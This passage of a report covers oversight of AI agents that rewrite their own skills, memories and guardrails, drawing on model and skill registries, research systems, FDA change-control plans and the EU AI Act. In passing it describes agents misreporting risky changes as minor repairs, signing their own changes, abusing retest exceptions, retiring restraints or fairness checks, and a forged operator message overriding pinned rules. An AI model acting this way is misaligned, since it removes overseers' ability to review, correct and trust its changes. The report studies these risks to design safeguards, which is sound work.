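| Separate proposer, tester and approver | An agent passing its own bad change | Extra tests, and sometimes lost skills | Moderate, but no study here isolates the separation |
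| Read-only shared store | One agent's new mistake reaching the others | Lessons wait for someone to publish them | No direct test |
| Human approval above a risk threshold | Serious changes that nobody has seen | Staff time and attention | No direct test |
| Cap on changes per period | Mass deletions, and changes that outrun testing | Slower improvement | Indirect, and partly unfavourable |

The evidence is clearest for protected components. Chen's constraint pinning copies each rule back into the agent's context after every compaction. This cut violations from 30 per cent to zero and added about 47 tokens. Agents with pinned rules completed 99 per cent of permitted actions, compared with 90 per cent when the rule was part of the full conversation, so pinning did not reduce useful work. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) proposes a similar design that extracts users' constraints and keeps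 them separate from the summary.

Pinning failed when a forged operator message in the conversation cancelled the rule. Violations rose to 17 per cent, and labelling the rule as impossible to override only reduced them to 10 per cent. Permission to change a protected component therefore has to come through a channel that the agent's text cannot imitate, such as a separate login. The protection must also cover the component's wording, its description and the router's priorities. Hermes Agent's pins, for example, prevent removal but not rewriting. Because new memories can weaken a rule that nobody has changed, the office has to test the agent's behaviour as well as check the file.

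Separating roles means that the agent proposes a change, a different process tests it, and a person or a fixed rule approves it. Mao and colleagues built a partial version, in which a critic marks the unsafe parts of each new skill and an editor can delete or narrow those parts but never add text. Combined with the rule that retires harmful skills, it changed the new-session results as follows:

| Safeguard | Harmful outcomes in 150 tasks | Useful work completed |
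|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 53% |
| Selection by usefulness only | 12 | 72% |
| Critic and editor | 6 | 41% |
| Critic and editor, with checks that useful steps survive | 8 | 52% |
| SecureClaw, an existing rule-based audit | 7 | 60% |

The differences between 6, 7 and 8 harmful outcomes are too small to matter, so the simple rule-based audit did about as well on harm as the more elaborate system. It also preserved more useful work. Separate roles probably help most when the tester has different information, different credentials and, ideally, a different model, because a second copy of the proposer may miss the same problems.

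A read-only shared store suits a company where several agents load the same skills. An agent can note a lesson privately, but only a publishing process can add it to the store. This limits the spread of new mistakes but doesn't fix those already in the store. Mao and colleagues froze the library before the new session began, and harm still occurred in 15 of the 21 combinations.

Shao and colleagues' deployment checklist calls for human approval of changes above a risk threshold, including human review of any attempt to modify fundamental goals or safety constraints. They recommend this but did not test it. The threshold keeps the reviewer's workload manageable. If the accounts agent proposes 20 changes a day and 5 per cent affect payments, permissions or restraints, a person reviews one a day. The surrounding software should assign the risk level based on what the component can do, because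 an agent could describe a risky change as a minor repair.

Reading a skill may not be enough to catch a problem. In the same study by Mao and colleagues, a language model rated how legitimate the unsafe steps would look to a reviewer, and they averaged 3.9 out of 5 without safeguards. The person approving a risky skill therefore needs to see test results as well as the text.

A cap on changes, like a limit on creation, gives testers time to keep up. A cap on retirements would have reduced the damage when Hermes Agent's curator archived 54 of one user's skills in a single run. But a cap offers little protection against one bad change. In two combinations that Mao and colleagues examined closely, three harmful tasks raised the average rate of harm in new sessions from 16 to 35 per cent, and six more raised it only to 41.

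For the accounts office, a reasonable division would be:

| Component | Add or edit | Retire | Restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary skill or memory | The agent proposes, the admission gate decides | The agent proposes, a fixed test decides | The agent proposes, the admission gate decides |
| Skill that can spend money or send data out | The agent proposes, a person approves | Any member of staff can suspend it, and its owner retires it | A person approves |
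| Restraint | The agent proposes, a person approves | Only a person | Anyone, including the agent |
| Tests, ledger and permissions | Only a person | Only a person | Only a person |

The agent may restore a restraint but not retire one, because retiring one by mistake usually does more harm. That mistake may let money leave the account, whereas restoring a restraint by mistake delays some work until someone notices. There are exceptions, such as a block that holds up the payroll, so staff should receive an alert whenever the agent restores a restraint.

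### Guardrails that a system writes for itself

Restraints can also be learned components. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system that judges whether another agent's planned actions are safe. When EVOLVE meets a new kind of danger, it writes a guardrail tool, a small program that checks the request and the planned action for risks. EVOLVE then searches its library for a similar tool and combines the two if it finds one. An auditor checks the result for logical errors and ten types of security weakness. The auditor can repair a faulty tool up to three times, and the system discards the tool if it still fails.

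In one run on 252 recorded agent interactions, the library grew from 21 tools to 84, and the number of risk categories rose from 4 to 17. Cumulative accuracy rose from 86.7 to 94.4 per cent. EVOLVE also outscored four other defences on each of three benchmarks with each of four language models. The second premise does not hold in this system. The score counts both missed dangers and false alarms, so a good restraint raises it.

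Yang and colleagues also froze the finished library to find out how much the tools contributed. GPT-4o judged 78.2 per cent of cases correctly with the tools and 62.7 per cent without them. Nearly all the gain came from fewer false alarms, since the model already caught about 98 per cent of the unsafe cases without them. But the test reused the 252 interactions that the system had built the library from, so it does not show how well the tools work on new cases.

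The guardrails also had faults. With two of the models, more than a fifth of the new tools on average contained security weaknesses, although the instructions had warned against them. Four outside security researchers found weaknesses in 86 of 360 tools sampled before repair and in 26 of 360 sampled after it, so the audit clearly helps but doesn't remove every fault.

The auditor is less independent than the design suggests, because it runs on the same language model as the tool writer, with different instructions. Yang and colleagues measured the contribution of other parts of the system by removing them, but they never removed the auditor, so their results don't show how much the audit improves the final safety decisions.

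A subtler risk is that a combined tool may miss cases that an earlier version caught. One published example is a guardrail against reading sensitive files. Its first version raised an alarm if the agent used any of five commands to read a file and the command or request mentioned a password. The improved version recognises many more kinds of secret, but its opening check leaves out "less", one of the five commands. If the agent runs "less password.txt" after a request to show the password, only the first version raises an alarm. EVOLVE tries each combined tool on the current case, but the published procedure has no step that reruns the cases the earlier version caught.

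A regression test would have caught this. Let $H$ be a stored set of harmful cases, and let $g(x)=1$ mean that guardrail $g$ raises an alarm on case $x$. A new version may replace the old one without a person's approval only if

$$\{x\in H: g_{\text{old}}(x)=1\}\subseteq\{x\in H: g_{\text{new}}(x)=1\},$$

which means that it still catches every stored case the old version caught. The new version must also stay below a set rate of false alarms on harmless cases.

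EVOLVE has no procedure for retiring tools from its library. Its guardrails can therefore become outdated, like any other restraint, and may block more and more legitimate work as the library grows. The office could let such a system add guardrails that pass both tests, and have a person decide which ones to loosen or retire.

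## What model and skill registries offer

Dividing authority this way only works if a record outside the agent's control lists which version of each component people have approved and which one is in use. Companies that train their own models often keep this record in a model registry, a catalogue that gives each trained artefact a name, version, origin and release status. In the accounts library, a registry would suit the two adapters best, though several registries began to accept written skills in 2026.

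### How MLflow promotes and reverts a model

MLflow is an open-source platform for managing machine-learning projects. Its registry could describe the supplier-letters adapter like this:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Registered model | A unique name that groups all versions of one model | supplier-letters |
| Version | A number that rises by one with each new registration under that name | 4 |
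| Alias | A movable name that points to one version | champion |
| Tag | A label made of a key and a value | validation_status: approved |
| Lineage | A link to the run, logged model or notebook that produced the version | The training run of 12 May |

A program can ask for a fixed version, with the address `models:/supplier-letters/4`, or for whichever version has an alias, with `models:/supplier-letters@champion`. Suppose the office has tested version 5 and wants the agent to use it. MLflow's *Model Registry Workflows* gives the single call that does this:

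`set_registered_model_alias("supplier-letters", "champion", 5)`

The agent gets version 5 the next time it loads the adapter, and nobody has to edit the agent's code. If the new letters are bad, the office can revert the change by making the same call with a 4 at the end. Copies of the agent that have already loaded version 5 will keep using it until they reload the adapter, so the office should also restart every running copy. Otherwise some copies could be on version 4 and others on version 5, much like Knight's eight servers.

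Older releases of MLflow had four fixed stages for models: none, staging, production and archived. MLflow deprecated them in version 2.9.0, after long-running complaints that they were inflexible. A stage had to label a model's status, serve as the name programs used to load it, and show which environment it was in, such as testing or live use. Administrators could not set separate permissions for each stage. Now tags hold the status, aliases name the version to load, and each environment can have its own registered model with its own permissions.

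The separate permissions are the most useful registry feature for a library that an agent edits. The office could let the agent register adapters under dev.supplier-letters but let only staff copy them to prod.supplier-letters.

MLflow does not verify labels, so any program with the right permission can set a version's validation_status to "approved" without running a test. Deleting a version is permanent. The guide does not mention a history of the versions an alias has pointed to, so the office should record each alias change in its change ledger.

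MLflow's newer registry for tool servers (programs that give agents access to tools) reserves the alias "latest" for the highest-numbered active version, according to *Manage Versions and Aliases*. If the office reverts a version by moving "production" back from 2.0.0 to 1.0.0, any program that asks for "latest" still gets 2.0.0 until someone changes that version's status.

### Approval that triggers deployment

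In the registry of SageMaker, a machine-learning service from AWS, each model version has an approval status of pending, approved or rejected. AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model* explains that, in projects built from AWS's templates, approving a version starts its deployment. Rejecting an approved version deploys the latest version that is still approved.

This makes rollback quick, but the latest approved version may not be the right one. Suppose version 4 misspelled suppliers' names, so the office replaced it with version 5 but left version 4 marked as approved. Rejecting version 5 would then bring version 4 back. An automated pipeline can also set the status, so "approved" doesn't prove that a person looked at the model.

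AWS has added lifecycle stages to its model registry, while MLflow has moved away from them. AWS lets each customer define the stages (*Amazon SageMaker Model Registry now supports defining machine learning model lifecycle stages*, 2024), which avoids the main complaint about MLflow's four fixed stages.

### What AWS and Google record about a skill

AWS (2026) made its Agent Registry generally available on 31 August. It is a private catalogue of agents, tools and skills, with an approval process and an audit trail. According to AWS's *Concepts and terminology*, a skill's record has a name, a description and a version, and may include documentation and the location of the package or code repository. The record doesn't have to contain the skill itself. If it links to a repository that the agent can edit, the agent can change the skill's code without changing the approved record. The office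 should therefore link each record to a fixed version and store that version's hash.

A request to change a record's status in AWS includes a field for the reason, which Paws, a toolkit for using AWS from the R programming language, marks as required. But AWS's *GetRegistryRecord* returns only the reason for the current status. If the office retires a skill and later restores it, the reason for the retirement may remain only in the audit trail or the office's own ledger.

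Google's Agent Registry stores the skill itself. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Registry release notes* (2026), skills were first available in preview on 23 July and became generally available on 6 November, when Google also added automatic security scans. Each upload creates a revision that nobody can edit. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for revisions in the preview interface lists fields for a hash, a creation time, a size, the source of the upload, a state and a copy of the header from SKILL.md. It lists no field for the author, the test results or the reason for the change.

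The publisher field in the preview's record for the skill as a whole wouldn't help to identify an AI author. Google Cloud's *Register skills* says that every skill a customer creates goes to the same default private publisher, so a skill written by the accounts agent and one written by a clerk would have the same publisher. A platform's audit log may show which account uploaded the skill, but this distinguishes the two authors only if the agent has its own account.

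Google has a second service, Skill Registry, and expects agents to manage the skills in it. Google Cloud's *Skill Registry overview* describes a built-in skill that lets agents create, search for and manage other skills. *Skill Registry* (2026), a skill that Google published for agents, includes instructions for permanently deleting skills. The automatic checks that the overview describes cover format and size, such as whether the package contains a SKILL.md file, so a well-formed skill that pays suppliers twice would pass them.

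According to Google Cloud's *Create and manage skills*, Skill Registry permanently reserves a skill's identifier, so no one can reuse it even after the skill is deleted.

### A library that changes every hour

In the preview of AWS's registry, any update returned a record to draft status, and someone had to submit and approve it again (InfoQ, 2026). If the accounts agent changed one skill every hour, the office would have 168 changes to review each week, which would take 28 hours at ten minutes per review.

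An administrator can turn on automatic approval instead. A skill can then be marked "approved" without anyone having reviewed it, although AWS assures users that everything they find in the registry has been reviewed. Google's Agent Registry is faster by default. According to Google Cloud's *Manage skill revisions*, a new revision automatically becomes the active version, and an operator can later switch the skill back to an older one. This suits frequent changes, but a faulty revision is active as soon as it is uploaded. With either setting, the office has to run its admission gate before the agent uploads anything, because the registry only records the result.

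These registries also version components one at a time, which is a bigger difficulty. If a new configuration changes five components, the office has to move five aliases, and a task that starts after the third move gets a mixture of old and new components that nobody has tested. Google's preview documentation mentions composite bundles of skills, but Google Cloud's *REST Resource* page for skills lists only the simple type as a value users can choose.

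The closest thing to a joint version is a proposal for MLflow. *RFC-0005 and RFC-0006* (jwm4, 2026) suggest a registry with skill groups, each of which fixes the exact versions of its members. A group could contain skills, agents, tool servers and hooks (small programs that run at set points in an agent's work), but not a base model. The proposal dates from April 2026 and was still a draft at the end of that month. Its commit messages name Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. Most skill registries record less than this about an AI's part in a skill.

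The office doesn't have to wait for groups, because MLflow lets users wrap almost anything in a small Python class and register it as a model. The office could register the list that defines each tested configuration. Configuration 64 would be one version of an item called accounts-library, and moving the alias "current" back to configuration 63 would revert every component on the list in one step. The agent must then load only the components on the list, and the office must keep all the listed files.

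The list should include the router and its settings, since registries usually leave these out. In Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), an agent searches a registry and loads skills while it works. Skill Registry's search uses each skill's display name and description. Users can change the display name, so renaming a skill could send tasks elsewhere while every revision stays the same. Wording affected search results in a test of AWS's registry described by InfoQ, where one of three Japanese queries found nothing until the records had descriptions in both languages.

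Registries also contain little information about what depends on a component. MLflow's lineage links a version to the run that produced it, but its guides don't describe a list of the programs that use that version. The draft proposal would match skills to records of agents' runs, which could supply part of that list. Until then, the office has to keep its own list.

### SkillsVote: deciding which evidence may change a skill

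Some research systems do decide whether to make a change. In *SKILLSVOTE*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) first collected more than 1.68 million public skills from GitHub. They removed badly formatted files and duplicates, then had a model assess each remaining skill's quality, its software requirements and whether anyone could check its results. Names were poor identifiers, since more than 5,000 of the skills were called skill-creator. Popularity was also a poor guide, since at every stage of filtering most skills came from repositories with fewer than 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes.

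In SkillsVote, a separate agent searches the library before a task and recommends a few skills. After the task, SkillsVote divides the record of the run into subtasks, each with one objective and at most one skill. It then attributes each result to the skill, the agent's own exploration, the environment or a faulty test. Only a successful subtask that contains a reusable discovery can change the library. SkillsVote groups similar discoveries, then either makes the smallest edit that the evidence supports, creates a new skill or leaves the library unchanged.

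The researchers tested this on two sets of programming tasks with three models. The table gives the change in percentage points compared with no skills, for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 in that order:

| Source of the skills | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| SkillsVote, learning during the test | +2.6, +1.1, +0.9 | +2.7, +2.6, +1.2 |
| A model writing skills straight from finished runs | +2.6, −4.1, −1.0 | +1.0, +2.3, −2.6 |
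| SkillsVote, trained earlier on 48 related tasks | +7.8, +5.8, +1.4 | Not tested |
| About 10,000 filtered public skills | +3.7, +4.0, −1.7 | −3.4, +1.5, −2.3 |

SkillsVote's gains during the test are small. Each SWE-Bench Pro score comes from a single run of 731 tasks, so if the runs were independent, the standard error of a difference would be about 2.6 points. Still, all six results are positive, which would be unlikely if the method had no effect.

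The last row is the most relevant to registries. Its skills came from repositories with more than 1,000 stars and had passed checks of format, duplication and quality, yet they lowered the score in three of six comparisons. On the hardest Terminal-Bench tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 10 points lower with them. A skill that passes a registry's quality check therefore still needs to be tested with the model and tasks it will be used with.

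Finding the right skill also gets harder as a registry grows. In a separate test with GPT-5.5, SkillsVote placed every needed skill among its top ten for 90.7 per cent of queries when the library held 1,000 skills, and for 62.7 per cent when it held 79,141.

Only successes can change the library, so a skill that always fails provides no acceptable evidence for an edit until the agent finds a way around the problem. The update step can edit or create skills but cannot retire them, so the accounts office would still need a separate retirement test.

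### SkillWiki: maintenance without a person

*SkillWiki* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a registry that also covers retirement. Its eight states are raw experience, candidate, draft, verified, released, degraded, deprecated and archived. "Degraded" is a useful addition because it marks a skill that has started to fail, before anyone decides whether to repair or retire it.

SkillWiki monitors each skill's success rate, delays and repeated failures. When a skill gets worse, it proposes repairing, splitting, replacing or retiring it. Each proposal starts with a snapshot of the old version, followed by a structured comparison, a review and a release. SkillWiki also keeps a graph that links every skill to its source material, tests, past runs, versions and dependencies, which is much more than the cloud registries record.

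By default, however, software agents write the proposals, review them and release the results. A person can overrule them at any point, but nobody has to. The accounts office would have to change this default for skills that can spend money, because those skills need a person's approval.

The evaluation gives little evidence of how strict the review is. SkillWiki turned 99 of 125 documents, scripts and other sources into candidate skills, and all 99 then entered the governed library. Either every candidate was sound or the checks were lenient, and the published results don't show which. One skill also went through all eight states as a demonstration. Huang and colleagues did not test whether the skills help agents, and they list the behaviour of much larger libraries and long-term stability as open questions.

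### What a signature proves

A hash stored next to a file offers little protection if an intruder can replace both. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the file's hash,

$$s=\text{Sign}_{\text{private}}\bigl(H(x)\bigr),$$

and anyone with the matching public key can check that $s$ belongs to the file $x$. An intruder who changes the file can't produce a new signature without the private key. A model or skill usually consists of several files, so the signer lists the hash of every file and signs the list.

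A valid signature proves that someone with access to the key signed exactly these files, but it doesn't identify who wrote them. If the accounts agent can use the office's key, it can sign its own changes, and each will look as if the office had approved it. The key should therefore belong to the service that installs changes, which would sign a component only after the component has passed the admission gate and received any required approval.

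A signature also does not show that a component works. Pasupathy (2026) similarly notes in *What Is an Agent Skills Registry?* that verified publishers and clean security scans do not establish that a skill's business logic is correct. The mislabelled Llama adapter from the audit of public adapters could have had a valid signature from its maker and would still have damaged the model.

A signature also stays valid after the office retires a version. Someone could reinstall read-invoice 1.3.0, with its known faults, and the signature check would pass. To prevent this, the office can sign the numbered list for each configuration and have the agent's software refuse any list older than the current one, unless a person has authorised a rollback.

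### What each approach supplies

Configuration management provides procedures for identification, change control, status accounting and audit, while registries provide storage and some automation:

| Need | Configuration management | Model registries | Skill registries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unique names and version labels, including for tests and tools | A name and number for each version | Google: fixed revisions with hashes. AWS: a description, with the files possibly elsewhere |
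| Lineage | The change request and its originator | MLflow: a link to the run that produced the version | Google's preview: the upload source only. SkillWiki: source material, runs and earlier versions |
| Joint version | Baselines, if the plan covers every part | No built-in version of the whole library, but the office can register a list in MLflow | Skill groups, in a draft proposal for MLflow |
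| Test evidence | A record of who verified the change and when | A status label, which may have no test behind it | Mostly format checks and security scans. SkillWiki: links to tests |
| Retirement reason | The stated need for the change | An optional tag or description | AWS: required for a status change. Google's preview: no field |
| Restoration | A reviewed baseline to return to | MLflow: move an alias, unless someone has deleted the version | Google: point to an earlier revision. AWS: the office may have to keep the files itself |

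## Changes approved in advance: how regulators treat systems that keep learning

Approving a range of changes in advance, as some regulators already do, avoids the need to review every change to a fast-changing library. The developer states which changes may occur, how it will test each one and which results will stop a change. Changes within the approved range need no further approval, though others might.

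The accounts office could write an envelope for read-invoice. Under it, the agent could add a new supplier's layout if the new version still reads at least 196 of 200 stored invoices correctly, but it could not change how the skill calculates tax. Staff would then review the envelope once instead of every layout, and would rely on those 200 invoices to catch a bad layout.

### The FDA's change control plans

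The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls its version a predetermined change control plan. A December 2022 law lets a manufacturer make a significant change to a device without a new application if the change follows a plan the agency has authorised. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), calls for a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact, as did the December 2024 version. It also explains when a change still needs a new application, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

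Under the FDA's December 2024 text, the description should list a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. For each change, it should state whether software or a person installs it, whether all devices or only some get it, and how often it will happen. Suitable changes include retraining for better accuracy, accepting images from a new camera, and improving results for a subgroup of the approved patients. The device's intended use has to stay the same.

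The modification protocol covers data, retraining, performance tests and the update itself. The manufacturer must keep test data away from the people and programs that develop the model, and explain how it will prevent repeated tests from revealing the answers. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version. If the new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and does not install the change. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. An agent that diagnosed its own failures could abuse that exception, so someone else should diagnose them.

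The rules for stopping a change after installation are looser. The guidance calls for manufacturers to monitor their devices and includes a question about whether they have criteria for rolling back an update "if applicable", but it sets no rollback threshold itself.

The impact assessment compares the original device with versions that each have only one of the modifications. It then describes the benefits and risks, how the tests control the risks, how the modifications affect one another, and their combined effect.

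The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan may be selling the device illegally. Changing the plan generally requires a new application. The equivalent rule for an agent is that it may not edit its own tests.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program warns intensive-care staff when a patient becomes unstable, and its plan allows retraining to improve performance. The retrained model can also predict instability before it starts, which nobody had planned. The manufacturer must submit a new application before marketing the device for that purpose, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. A system that writes its own library of skills would probably often gain abilities that its plan didn't cover.

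### A ventilator that adapts to one hospital

Another FDA example is software that recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider can then enter. Its plan allows retraining for patients with a particular condition, with different versions at different sites. Suppose the manufacturer keeps the base model frozen and stores what it learns from each hospital in a separate adapter. With invented figures, the plan might contain:

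| Part of the plan | Entry for a hospital adapter |
|---|---|
| Change | One adapter per hospital, for adults with one named lung disorder, updated at most once a quarter |
| Local trigger | At least 300 new patient records, and recommendations that vary by more than 8% from the target |
| Data | Records from that hospital, with the most recent patients kept for testing |
| Test | Variation of at most 5%, with no rise in adverse events, against both the original software and the hospital's current version |
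| Halt | Any failed test blocks installation, and a rise in adverse events afterwards restores the previous version |
| Update | A technician installs the adapter, and clinicians see its version number |
| Impact | The router may apply the adapter to patients without the disorder |

If the manufacturer meets every condition, the hospital gets its adapter without a new application. In the FDA's example, the manufacturer later has to use a different reference standard (the method that defines a correct answer). That update probably needs a new application, even though the plan allowed retraining for the same patients.

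The FDA's guidance says test data should generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data, which does not suit local components well. If an adapter is meant for one hospital, results from other hospitals do not show how well it works there, so the manufacturer would have to justify testing it on later patients from the same hospital. There may not be many such patients. By the formula used for admission tests, detecting a fall from 90 to 85 per cent in acceptable recommendations takes about 680 patients for each version. A hospital that treats 60 a year would need more than eleven years to see that many.

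In this example, the manufacturer builds the adapter and decides to install it. The guidance also covers changes that software installs automatically, and suggests that manufacturers set clear boundaries for them. How tight those boundaries should be is still unsettled. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a set of agency slides on generative AI for mental health, lists the question among matters to consider, along with how specific a plan can be for this technology.

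### Could a plan include automatic retirement?

The guidance does not discuss retiring a component or rule it out. The closest topic it covers is rolling back an update. Retiring a hospital adapter should be easier to approve in advance than creating one, because when the manufacturer applies, it can already test the software without the adapter but cannot test an adapter that does not exist yet.

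A workable retirement clause would name the adapters it covers and set a fixed trigger, such as two consecutive quarterly tests in which an adapter did no better than the original software. The device would then return to the original software, log the reason and notify the clinicians, provided that software had recently been tested on the hospital's current patients. If several of the device's adapters affected one another, the plan would also have to cover the combinations that could remain after any were retired.

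A clause that let an agent retire "any skill it considers redundant" would be far too vague, because nobody could work out which device would result. The clause should also bar the agent from retiring restraints, since planned changes are supposed to maintain or improve safety or effectiveness. By that standard, it would be hard to justify retiring an upper limit on breath volume merely because it had not triggered for a year.

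### The European rules and their dates

The EU's AI Act puts much stricter duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, than on most others. Before selling such a system, the provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. An agent that only processes invoices probably isn't high-risk, but it would be if it also ranked job applicants.

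Five provisions matter most for a system that keeps changing:

| Provision | Content | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(23) | Defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the initial assessment did not plan for, and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 43(4) | Requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, and exempts changes that the provider determined in advance | 2 August 2026 |
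| Article 12 | Requires automatic event logs throughout the system's lifetime | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 15(4) | Requires providers of systems that continue to learn to limit harmful feedback loops | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 19 | Requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The last three were due to apply to listed uses such as recruitment in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the date depend on when technical standards became available. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) instead set two fixed dates, the earlier for the listed uses and the later for AI in certain products under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

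As of December 2026, only the definition and the reassessment rule apply. The reassessment rule has little effect so far, because the new timetable also postponed the provisions that classify systems as high-risk.

The exemption in Article 43(4) is the European version of the envelope. As reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, it covers changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider determined those changes at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The article has no counterpart to the FDA's detailed protocol. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

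Article 12 requires logs that help to identify a substantial modification, so a provider would be wise to log every component that the system adds or retires, although the Act does not list those events. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for this purpose. If an agent changes one component a week, it makes a hundred changes in nearly two years, but a six-month log contains only the last 26.

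Article 15(4) requires the provider to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs later become inputs. For example, a recruitment agent might reject older applicants, then learn from those decisions to reject more of them. The provision does not mention an agent that retires a fairness check because the check slows it down.

### Where the rules assume a developer

Both sets of rules cover changes that a developer plans, even if software later carries them out. Neither covers a system that devises a new kind of change, writes the test for it and decides to install it.

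The European Commission's *Recital 128* page reproduces the Act's explanation of the exemption, which describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Revising a skill for ranking applicants fits that description. Adding a skill for analysing video interviews or retiring a check does not clearly fit, because it adds or removes a function.

It is also unclear who is responsible when a system modifies itself. CERRE explains that a third party who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider. If an agent rewrites its own ranking skill, the provider could be the original developer, who designed it to do so, or the office, which supplied the experience it learned from. The developer seems the more natural choice, but the Act does not settle this. CERRE also notes that general-purpose agents may begin high-risk work without anyone having deployed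 them for it. Such an agent has never had a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed baseline to compare it with.

The transitional rule leaves a similar gap. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The Act does not specify whether changes a system makes to itself count.

### A hundred permitted changes

Like the gate in the robot study, an envelope that limits only single changes can let small losses add up. Imagine a recruitment agent that makes a hundred edits to its ranking skill. After each one, the provider runs the same 1,000 past applications and checks that overall accuracy is still 90 per cent. It also checks that accuracy for applicants over 50 has fallen by no more than two percentage points since the previous version. Every edit passes:

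| Applicants | Number | Mistakes by the original | Mistakes after 100 changes | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 100 | 10 | 60 | 40% |
| 50 or under | 900 | 90 | 40 | 95.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 90% |

Every other edit removed one mistake for the younger group and added one for the older group. No single edit lowered the older group's accuracy by more than one point, but together the edits cut it by more than half. Nobody assessed the final system as a whole.

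Under the AI Act, the provider could argue that it had planned for every edit and that none was a substantial modification. A regulator could reply that the edited system falls outside the original risk assessment. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification, though it acknowledges that this would mean extra work for providers. The Act sets no schedule for such checks.

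The FDA's approach is stronger here because the agency asks manufacturers to compare the changed device with the original and to assess the combined effect of all planned changes. In the patient-monitoring example, the model's ability to detect instability must stay within a set margin of the original's however many times the manufacturer retrains it, which limits cumulative change. But the combined assessment depends on a short list of known changes, and nobody can write such a list for a hundred skills that an agent has yet to invent.

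For a library, a cumulative limit would compare every new configuration $C_k$ with the reviewed baseline $C_0$:

$$m_j(C_0)-m_j(C_k)\le D_j \quad\text{for every measure } j.$$

Here $m_j$ is a score for which higher is better, such as accuracy for one group of applicants, and $D_j$ is the largest total drop allowed in that score. With a limit of five points for each group, the recruitment agent would have had to stop at its twelfth edit. A person would then review the whole configuration and either restore an earlier version or approve a new baseline.

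Measuring total loss also makes small losses easier to detect once they add up. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 90 to 89.7 per cent takes about 159,000 test cases per version. After ten such falls, accuracy is 87 per cent, and about 1,800 cases per version are enough to detect the total loss.

The comparison has to include everything that uses the system's output. CERRE describes a hospital where one program scores patients' risk before surgery. A second program uses the score to adjust anaesthetic doses, a third uses it to set ward alarm thresholds, and a fourth allocates beds using the third program's results. A planned update makes the first program more accurate for elderly patients but slightly changes what its scores mean, so the ward alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed them. Testing the first program against its own baseline would show only an improvement.

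The original can also become too easy to match. If new invoice layouts reduce the baseline's accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent, a new version that scores 68 per cent is within a five-point limit but still misreads almost a third of invoices. The office therefore also needs a fixed minimum accuracy. Only a person should be able to approve a new baseline, because an agent that could reset it after every change would have no limit on its cumulative change.
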